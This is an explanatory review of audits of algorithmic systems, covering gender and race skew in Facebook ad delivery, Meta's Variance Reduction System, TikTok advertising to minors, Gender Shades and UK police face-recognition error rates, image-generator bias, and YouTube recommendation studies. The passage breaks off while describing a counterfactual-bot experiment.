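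On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew, and the ninth narrowly showed one in the unexpected direction. With nine tests at the 5% level, there is a 37% chance of at least one significant result even if no skew exists. But the LinkedIn samples were small, partly because the platform hides the county when very few viewers live there. In one run, women made up 54% of the identifiable audience for Instacart and 49% for Domino's. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points. LinkedIn clearly did not have skews as large as Facebook's, but the tests could have missed smaller ones.

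Imana and colleagues had asked the platforms to show these advertisements to likely applicants, so Facebook could reply that it was following the advertiser's instructions. They therefore repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" setting, which aims only for as many viewers as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine comparisons. The advertiser's request for applicants probably made the skew worse, but it was not the only cause.

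### The housing case and its settlements

In March 2019 HUD sued Facebook, accusing it of "encouraging, enabling, and causing" violations of the Fair Housing Act. The company replied that HUD had no evidence that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination. Days later, Ali and colleagues published evidence of such discrimination.

Facebook also settled several private lawsuits that year by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code. The agreement limited advertisers' choices but did not change how Facebook selected who saw the advertisements within the targeted audience, and Imana's team found the skew in job advertisements two years later. Ali and colleagues had warned that such limits could make delivery matter more, since advertisers who must choose broader audiences leave more of the selection to Facebook.

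The law was unsettled on whether platforms are liable for how they deliver advertisements. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what others publish on them, and Facebook had argued in court that advertisers alone decide where and to whom their advertisements go. The audits undermine that argument, because the advertisements reached skewed audiences even though the advertisers had asked for balanced ones.

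In 2022 the Department of Justice and Meta, Facebook's parent company, reached a settlement that covered delivery itself. Meta had to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements, and it later extended the system voluntarily to jobs and credit. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. Meta first takes the people whom the advertiser's settings allow and calculates what share of all the advertising they saw in the past 30 days went to each group. It compares this with the share of the housing advertisement's impressions that each group receives:

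variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% but receive 40% and 60% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. To match the eligible shares, one impression in ten would have to move from women to men. When the variance is too high, Meta changes its bids for some users to bring the impression shares closer to the eligible shares. It uses the gender that users report and estimates race from surname and ZIP code.

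For housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% by gender in 91.7% of cases and by estimated race in 81.0%. Guidehouse, an outside firm, checks Meta's figures every four months. Meta pays the firm, subject to the department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, but it runs no advertisements of its own and cannot examine the data behind those totals.

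### Did the change work?

Imana and colleagues independently tested the new system by running the same advertisements with and without it. They took six advertisements for things other than housing, including a hair product, golf and two universities, and labelled one copy of each as housing, which switched the system on. They did not use real housing advertisements because Meta might have rejected the unlabelled copies. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget.

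By race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. By gender, it was below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons even without the system. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that used the system, which makes those advertisements look closer to the target than they may have been. The raw audiences are more convincing. The hair-product advertisement's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with the housing label.

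When the same advertisement had a job or credit label, 55–60% of the users it reached were Black, not far below the share without the system. Meta's voluntary extension therefore did much less than the version required by the settlement. The comparison used only one advertisement, which was not for a job or a loan, and repeated it on three audiences. But a system that handled all three labels the same way should have produced similar audiences.

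Even for housing, the correction reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% across the 36 pairs and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, meaning that the gap narrows because the better-served group loses while the other group gains nothing.

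The settlement permits this because it measures shares of impressions and sets no minimum for the number of people reached. An advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equally shared between men and women. The requirement also counts each advertisement equally, regardless of its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, which the researchers used as a stand-in for housing advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta could in principle leave that 19% uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race, though the researchers did not find that it does so.

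Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, the advertisement reached more people in each group than under Meta's system. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, and Meta would have to split the budget itself, because most advertisers don't know their audience's race and aren't allowed to target by it. Still, the result shows that Meta could reduce the skew without reaching fewer people.

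### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The Facebook audits start with an advertisement and examine who sees it. To learn which advertisements a particular kind of user receives, auditors have to start with the user. *The DSA's Blind Spot*, a 2026 audit of TikTok, did this with pairs of sock puppets of the same gender and with the same interest, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. It tested a European Union rule that bars platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which here means using data about people to predict their interests.

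The accounts connected through Germany in December 2025. Each spent a day searching for and liking videos on its topic, then an hour a day for ten days on TikTok's main feed, watching relevant videos and skipping the rest. The researchers used a language model to classify videos as relevant or not, and later used another model to identify the advertising. They dropped a fourth pair, whose topic was politics, because its videos were too hard to classify. The other three pairs were shown 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. In a sample checked by hand, about 90% of the model's labels for the type of advertising were correct.

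| Interest | Advertising in the minor's feed | Advertising in the adult's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 26.0% | 22.6% |
| Fitness | 5.1% | 22.8% |
| Gaming | 5.9% | 23.7% |

The researchers measured profiling as the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest, minus the share on that topic among other accounts of the same age. If 60% of the beauty account's advertisements were about beauty, compared with 10% for the other minors, the profiling effect would be 50 percentage points. The researchers found no profiling of minors in advertisements that companies had bought from TikTok. But videos in which influencers or brands promoted products, often without a label, closely matched the minors' interests. The effect was five to eight times as strong as for bought advertisements shown to adults.

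The EU rule does not cover these videos, because it defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote. The researchers want the definition widened. Their data support the claim that such promotion reaches minors according to their interests. But the audit used only one account for each age and interest, so chance differences between accounts could explain some of the gaps in the table. The audit also cannot show that TikTok selects these videos because they are commercial. The beauty account had liked and bookmarked beauty videos, and showing it more of them would also show it more beauty promotions, even if TikTok cannot tell which videos are promotions.

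## Gender Shades and the error rates of commercial face analysis

Software that analyses faces gives answers that are right or wrong, so auditors can test it more directly than advertising, where an audit can show that an audience is skewed but nobody knows what the correct audience would have been. Auditors collect photographs, label them with the correct answers, send them to several products and compare how often each product errs for each group. They do not simulate users, and they need no noise baseline because a product normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same photograph.

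*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested products that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman.

### A test set of parliamentarians

Most of the people in the existing standard sets of face photographs had light skin. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government test set, and 86.2% of Adience, a set for testing age and gender classification. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail on most of them and still score well.

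Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set of face images from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Government websites publish these portraits under permissive licences. They chose these countries because the parliaments had relatively many women and the populations were near opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

Gender Shades labelled faces by skin type instead of race. People who count as Black in the United States have a wide range of skin colours, so a test set could contain many Black faces but few with dark skin. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Skin type also matters technically, because default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin.

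The skin type labels follow the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. It runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Three people, including the two researchers, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin types. A label based on a photograph can easily be off by one type, so the researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker". They inferred gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

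In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ (also known as Megvii) on the portraits. It included Microsoft and IBM partly for their market share, and Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asian and Western countries tended to work better on faces from their own regions. The table gives the share of each group that each product mislabelled.

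| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All men | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| All darker-skinned people | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
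| All lighter-skinned people | 53.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Among the products tested, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. IBM's product mislabelled about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women and one of 385 lighter-skinned men. The 95% interval for the 34.7% rate runs from about 29% to 40%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

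The results for Face++ show why Gender Shades examined intersectional subgroups. Face++ was about as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, and nearly all of its errors on darker-skinned people were on women. Comparing error rates by skin type alone (16.5% for darker skin and 4.7% for lighter skin) would suggest a problem for darker-skinned people in general.

### How an average hides the gap

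A product's overall error rate is the average of its subgroup rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the test set. For IBM,

0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3

= 7.39 + 3.00 + 1.65 + 0.09 ≈ 12.1%.

A buyer who saw only the overall error rate of 12.1% would expect the product to be right about seven times in eight. For darker-skinned women, it was right less than two times in three, and errors on their faces made up 7.39 of the 12.1 percentage points, or 61% of all errors.

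The average also depends on who is in the test set. IJB-A was 4.4% darker-skinned women, 16.0% darker-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. With those shares and the same subgroup error rates, IBM's overall error would be about 5.1%, less than half the rate measured in Gender Shades, with no change to the software.

The published figures have two small flaws. Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of faces labelled female that are women's. But their numbers are consistent only if the error rate is the share of each group's faces that a product got wrong. The weighted sum for Face++ is also 9.2%, not the 10.0% given in the paper. Neither flaw affects the contrast between groups.

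### Skin type or photograph

In the full test set, skin type almost coincides with continent. About 97% of the European parliamentarians had lighter skin, and 86% of the African ones had darker skin. The European portraits also tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, so any trouble the products had with the African portraits might have come from resolution and pose rather than the faces themselves.

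Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were consistent and showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people. The pattern persisted, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, while no product exceeded 1.6% for lighter-skinned men or women. Only about 27 of the lighter-skinned South Africans were women. Zero errors among 27 people are compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 10%, still well below all three rates for darker-skinned women.

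This makes photograph quality an unlikely explanation, but it does not isolate skin colour as the cause. The researchers suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data. Two sets of portraits differ in many ways, unlike a pair of sock puppets, so this audit shows which people the products failed on but not why.

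### Retesting the companies

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products on the same portraits in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, the largest improvement for any group. Since the highest starting rate was 34.7%, none of the three could still have been above about 17%. Overall error rates had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

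Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product had an error rate of 31.37% for darker-skinned women and 8.66% overall. For Kairos, a smaller face-analysis company, the figures were 22.50% and 6.60%. Darker-skinned women accounted for roughly three-quarters of the errors at both companies.

Comparing the three publicly named companies with the other two does not isolate the effect of naming, because the auditors did not choose which companies to name at random. They picked large firms with public demonstrations of their software, and such firms may have had more staff working on face analysis or more concern for their reputations. The comparison also lacks a baseline, because nobody had run the portraits through Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017. Those two companies might have improved just as much from a worse starting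 point.

The timing and pattern of the changes still suggest that the audit had an effect. The updates came soon after it and reduced errors most where it had found the worst results, though companies update such products anyway, and a routine update could have reduced errors across the board. Amazon's error rate of 31.37% would be surprising if the whole industry had been solving the problem regardless. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, could also read it once it was published, so comparing named and unnamed companies would tend to understate the true effect of an audit.

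Publicly naming the companies probably sped up the improvement, though the data don't show by how much. A stronger study would first measure a larger group of companies, then randomly choose whose results to publish immediately. Auditors might reasonably object to withholding results about a product the public already uses.

### Objections and replies

A gender classifier chooses between two labels, while a face recognition system compares a face with stored faces to find out whose it is, and a company can do one well and the other badly. The harms people fear most come from recognition. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, cite the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man whom a recognition system had matched to a surveillance image. Buolamwini and Gebru did not claim to have measured recognition, and they called for similar tests of it. This difference makes it wrong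 to quote 34.7% as the error rate of police face recognition, but it does not undermine the audit's finding about gender classification.

The audit's treatment of gender as binary has a similar defence. The products returned only "male" or "female", so the auditors used the same two categories to score the answers. The companies did not explain whether the labels meant identity or biological sex. The auditors called this binary view of gender reductionist. The audit therefore did not measure how the products treated transgender or non-binary people.

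Official portraits are easier to analyse than ordinary photographs because the light is steady and the face is turned towards the camera. Buolamwini and Gebru chose them deliberately and argued that error rates would be higher on harder images. Aslam and colleagues found some support for this when they trained their own gender classifiers and compared accuracy across groups that combined race and age with lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. Accuracy in the worst group was as much as 26.43 percentage points below the overall figure. Their classifiers were not commercial products, and the worst of many small groups will look somewhat worse than it is by chance, even though Aslam and colleagues left out the smallest. But the study gives good reason to think that posed portraits understate the problem.

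In January 2019, Amazon said that Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version of its product, Rekognition, and that it advised police to accept only matches with at least 99% confidence. The 99% rule applies to matching one face with another, which the researchers had not tested. Amazon's objection about the version is more persuasive when applied to what it was selling by 2019, but customers could use the older version when the researchers tested it. Amazon was right that results can change with the threshold. Auditors can address this by reporting results at several thresholds, as official testers now do.

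The last objection is the hardest to answer. The portraits were available for download after the first audit, so a company could have tuned its product to those 1,270 faces without improving it for anyone else. Better training data for darker-skinned women would probably lower the error rate on any test set, but a second test on the same portraits cannot distinguish that broader improvement from tuning. Only a test on photographs the companies have not seen could do so.

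### Official tests of police face recognition

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that false positive rates in face recognition differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude, according to Balestrio's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026).

The most detailed recent evidence concerns the UK's Police National Database. Officers compare a "probe" image of an unknown person, for example from a security camera or a phone, with about 19 million custody photographs. The police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. Cognitec's software scores each stored face for its similarity to the probe and can limit the results to faces above a chosen threshold.

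The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software with 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and about 180,000 custody photographs. The photographs were split evenly among six groups: Asian, Black and white people of each sex. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer's photograph was in the database and 3,914 in which it was not. Any result in the second kind of search is wrong, so the false positive rate is the share of those searches that returned anyone.

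| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women, so it again varied by intersectional subgroup. Some press reports said the rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for white women. That ratio is unreliable because a few more or fewer errors would change the 0.1% greatly. The gap of nearly ten percentage points is more reliable. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%.

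At the strictest threshold, the system produced no false positives for anyone, but it found only 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. A missed match leaves a suspect unidentified, while a false positive puts an uninvolved person from the database in front of an investigator.

Who appears on the list also depends on whom the police search for, because most wrong candidates come from the same group as the person in the probe image. When the laboratory used equal numbers of probes from each group at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. When it weighted the probes to match arrests, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can matter more than bias in the algorithm. The weighted figures still show the algorithm's bias,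 since Black women accounted for only about 1% of those arrests and white men for 69%.

These numbers do not transfer directly to police work. The real database is about 100 times the size of the test database, which gives each search more chances to find a false match. It also does not contain equal numbers of people from each group. The volunteers' photographs were also sharper than much security footage.

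### The choice of threshold

According to the Home Office's summary, the share of correct matches is over 99% at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where false positives differ most between groups. The police had briefly used a stricter setting. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025), forces persuaded police leaders to drop it because it produced fewer potential suspects.

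Liberty Investigates and the Guardian found in internal documents that the stricter setting had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches much less, from 99.0% to 91.9%. Some of the lost leads must have been false, and blurred images may have scored too low even when the match was right. The documents do not show how many of the lost leads were useful and how many were false, which a police force would need to know before choosing a threshold.

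Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, but the Home Office did not publish the test until December 2025. The ICO, the UK's data regulator, learned of the bias only the week before publication and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Cognitec pointed out that the police were using version 5.5 of its software when 5.9 was available. It told Biometric Update, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that upgrades had significantly reduced the bias. Amazon's complaint was similar, but in this case the laboratory tested the version the police were using.

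The Home Office's main defence was that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators had not known that a match was only a lead that needed corroboration. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, adds that users had uploaded images that were blurred or contained several faces. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its figures don't measure how many false matches these human checks catch.

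### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors within a range of thresholds when tested on the same volunteers. It found every person who was in the database and returned no matches for those who were not. Differences appeared only outside that range. At a much stricter setting, for example, it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

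In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described this algorithm as proven to be "highly accurate and without bias" and said forces could start using it in 2027. The accuracy claim is well supported for clear photographs. The claim of no bias goes too far, because a test on which everyone scores 100% is too easy to reveal differences between groups. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and although none of them produced a false positive, the true share of Black women whose photographs would produce one could still be as high as 5%. A harder test, with images from real security cameras, would be more informative.

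The laboratory's definition of fairness adds to this difficulty because it counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A smaller sample makes any difference less likely to reach significance, so the definition works only with samples large enough to detect the gaps that matter.

The same qualification applies to live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports the laboratory's test of Corsight software that month. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds it examined for fairness. Essex Police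 had meanwhile paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

The government now plans a law that would require independent bias tests of any such technology the police use. It also plans a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. Suppliers to the police would then have to meet a testing requirement that the companies in *Gender Shades* did not face.

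### Image generators

An image generator creates faces rather than analyzing them, so its output cannot be right or wrong in the same way. Auditors instead count whom it depicts. Balestrio tested two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using the versions available on 28 January 2026. The four prompts included the word "photorealistic" and specified no gender, race or age. Balestrio ran each prompt 400 times on each generator, producing 3,200 images.

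| Prompt | Men in OpenAI's images | Men in Google's images |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

Across both generators, 38.5% of the images showed men, a fairly moderate figure that isn't representative of either generator. The gender split in OpenAI's images depended heavily on the prompt's wording, so an audit that used only one of these prompts could have reported a strong skew toward men or toward women. The study classed similar shares of each generator's images as white, 95.9% for Google's and 96.9% for OpenAI's.

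As with image search, judging bias requires a benchmark, but the choice of benchmark matters little here because neither the world nor the United States is close to 96% white.

Balestrio assigned gender and race with DeepFace, a face-analysis program of the general kind that *Gender Shades* tested, and did not treat its labels as ground truth. Mislabelling could hardly explain the difference between 6.3% and 70.6% men, but the racial figures are less certain. DeepFace classed none of Google's 1,600 images as Black or Asian, yet a separate measurement of skin colour placed many of them in the middle of the Fitzpatrick scale and a few in type V. Warm lighting and painted-on blush can make skin measure darker, and Balestrio could not fully remove their effect. Asking people from several countries to label a sample of the images would show how far DeepFace's categories can be trusted.

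## Whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to extreme videos

Researchers have disagreed about whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to extreme videos largely because they compared the recommendations with different things. They had to choose a comparison because no video is the correct one to recommend, whereas auditors of face analysis can check each answer against a correct label.

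In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in *The New York Times* that YouTube seemed to recommend something more extreme whatever a viewer's interest. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants. She wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* calls this passage one of the clearest statements of the idea. Critics called the progression to extreme videos a "rabbit hole". YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing time.

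### The comparison that the claim requires

The claim is that the recommender moves viewers further toward extreme videos than their own choices would. Suppose an auditor counts six far-right videos among the next 60 that a viewer would see by accepting every recommendation. If the viewer would have picked 12 far-right videos on their own, following the recommendations would halve their exposure. If they would have picked only two, it would triple their exposure.

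Records of what people watch have the opposite gap, because they contain the viewer's 12 videos but not the six that YouTube would have chosen. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) argues that neither kind of study can settle the question alone, and presents an experiment that observes both the viewer's choices and YouTube's.

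YouTube also changed its system during the dispute. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules. Later that year it claimed a 50% drop in watch time from recommendations of such videos, and a 70% drop when the viewer did not subscribe to the channel. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) reports that nobody had independently checked these figures against data on viewers' behaviour. The older system is no longer available to test.

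### Commenters and recommendation links

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues examined whether users moved from milder channels to far-right ones. They sorted 349 channels into four groups. Alt-right channels promoted white supremacist ideas, while Alt-lite channels flirted with those ideas but rejected the label. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. Large media channels served as a comparison. Because viewing histories are private, the researchers tracked users through 72 million public comments.

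The researchers tracked people who had commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017. Among those they could still follow in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, commented on an Alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the two milder groups.

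This is good evidence that many people moved towards more extreme channels, but it does not show why. Someone who hears a guest on a podcast and looks up the guest's channel leaves the same comments as someone who follows a recommendation.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million non-personalised recommendations between May and July 2019, then simulated viewers who followed five recommendations at random. A simulated viewer who started from an Alt-lite channel came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts when following recommended channels, and about once in 2,000 when following recommended videos. The video figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored the more than 75% of video recommendations that led to channels outside the study. The researchers said that they could not make bold claims about the algorithm, since personalised recommendations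 might look completely different.

Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, who also used accounts with no history, argued that YouTube favoured mainstream media and, if anything, had a deradicalising influence, according to *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*. Yet *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) cites the same work as showing that 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. Both claims can be true if more recommendations lead from extreme channels to moderate ones.

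### Misinformation and watch history

In a mid-2019 audit of conspiracy theories and vaccine misinformation, published in 2020, Eslam Hussein, Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra gave their sock puppets a viewing history. They found that an account's demographic details and location within the United States affected its results only after it had watched some videos. Watching a series of videos that promoted misinformation led YouTube to show the account more of them.

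Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, repeated part of this audit in March 2021 with the same scoring. A video scores 1 if it promotes misinformation, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it debunks it. For a page of n search results, with x_r the score of the result at rank r,

misinformation score = Σ x_r(n − r + 1) / [n(n + 1)/2],

so higher results count for more. A page with a promoting video first, a neutral one second and a debunking one third scores (3 + 0 − 1)/6 = 0.33. In reverse order it scores −0.33.

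Tomlein and colleagues had ten bots per topic each watch 40 videos promoting misinformation and then 40 debunking it. They had expected improvement after YouTube's pledges, but compared with 2019 they found less misinformation about the moon landing and "chemtrails" and more about vaccines and, in part, the 9/11 attacks. Watching the debunking videos generally reduced the misinformation YouTube offered, though the size of the reduction varied by topic.

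These experiments show that an account's history affects its recommendations, but not whether the recommender would have led someone to conspiracy videos in the first place, because the researchers chose the first 40 videos. A later crowdsourced audit, *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), found that YouTube's search results contained more videos opposing election misinformation than supporting it.

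### A hundred thousand trained accounts

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 automated sock puppets by having each watch 100 videos from one of five political positions, for 30 seconds per video. The researchers scored videos from −1 (left) to 1 (right) by counting the prominent left-wing and right-wing accounts followed by the people who had shared each video on Twitter, using much the same formula that Robertson and colleagues had used for websites. A video scoring above 0.6 counts as "very right". After training, each sock puppet opened YouTube's homepage and then followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 videos.

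The first video on the homepage was also very right 65.5% of the time for very-right bots, and very left 58.0% of the time for very-left bots. Along the trail, the average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right bots and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left bots. These averages cover only videos in the bot's own category, so they cannot show whether the trail as a whole became more extreme. The share of videos in that category is more informative. For very-right bots, the share of very-right videos was 37% higher at the end of the trail than at the start, but there was no such growth in very-left videos for very-left bots.

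The researchers also checked the recommendations against a list of 4,150 "problematic" channels. These channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and their share fell after that. But 36% of the bots encountered at least one. Small chances add up over many steps. For example, a 2% chance at each of 20 independent steps gives a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of at least one encounter. The list is also broad, with categories for socialists and religious conservatives as well as for white nationalists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory.

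The 2022 preprint of this audit said that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published version reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity, which more fairly describes a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale two units long. Neither version compares the recommended videos with what a viewer would have chosen. The bots had watched videos of only one political leaning and accepted every recommendation, and few real viewers do either.

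### What real viewers watched

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) studied the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. About 0.05% of users watched mainly far-right news. Far-right channels' share of all viewing time grew from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. Viewers did not move towards more extreme videos within a single sitting. Those who watched far-right videos also read far-right websites.

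The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips had already argued that YouTube served an audience that already existed rather than radicalising moderate viewers. The browsing records fit this account, but they do not include the recommendations that YouTube displayed, so they cannot show which ones people turned down.

Between July and December 2020, Chen and colleagues had 1,181 Americans use a browser extension that saved the recommendations beside each video they watched. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Only 6% of participants watched any extremist video, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of the views of these videos. About half of the views of alternative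 and extremist videos came from links outside YouTube. People who had expressed hostile attitudes to women in a survey two years earlier also spent more time watching such videos.

Earlier writers had rarely defined a rabbit hole. Chen and colleagues set four conditions and applied them one after another.

| Condition added | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
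| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel. Chen and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. The extension did not cover phones. A small percentage can still be many people, since 3% of a hundred million viewers would be three million. Some subscribers may also have found their channels through recommendations before 2019, in which case Chen and colleagues are attributing an earlier effect of the algorithm to the viewers' own taste.

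### Bots that copy a real viewer

The experiment with counterfactual bots used viewing records from October 2021 to December 2022. The researchers picked 125 histories, 93 of them from viewers of far-right news and 32 from viewers of centrist news. They deliberately included many far-right viewers, who accounted for only 1.12% of histories in the full sample. For each history, the experiment ran as follows:

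1. The researchers took 120 consecutive videos that one person had watched.
2. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account with no history, watched the first 60, so YouTube had the same information about all four.
3. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's actual next 60 videos.
4. The other three stopped copying and chose 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

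Subtracting a recommendation-following bot's partisan score from the control's gives a gap. If the gap is positive, the person's own path was further to the right than the path YouTube offered. The researchers modelled it as

gap = α + β₁t + β₂C + β₃R + β₄F,

where t is the number of videos since the bots separated, and C, R and F are the numbers of centrist, right-wing and far-right videos among the first 60.

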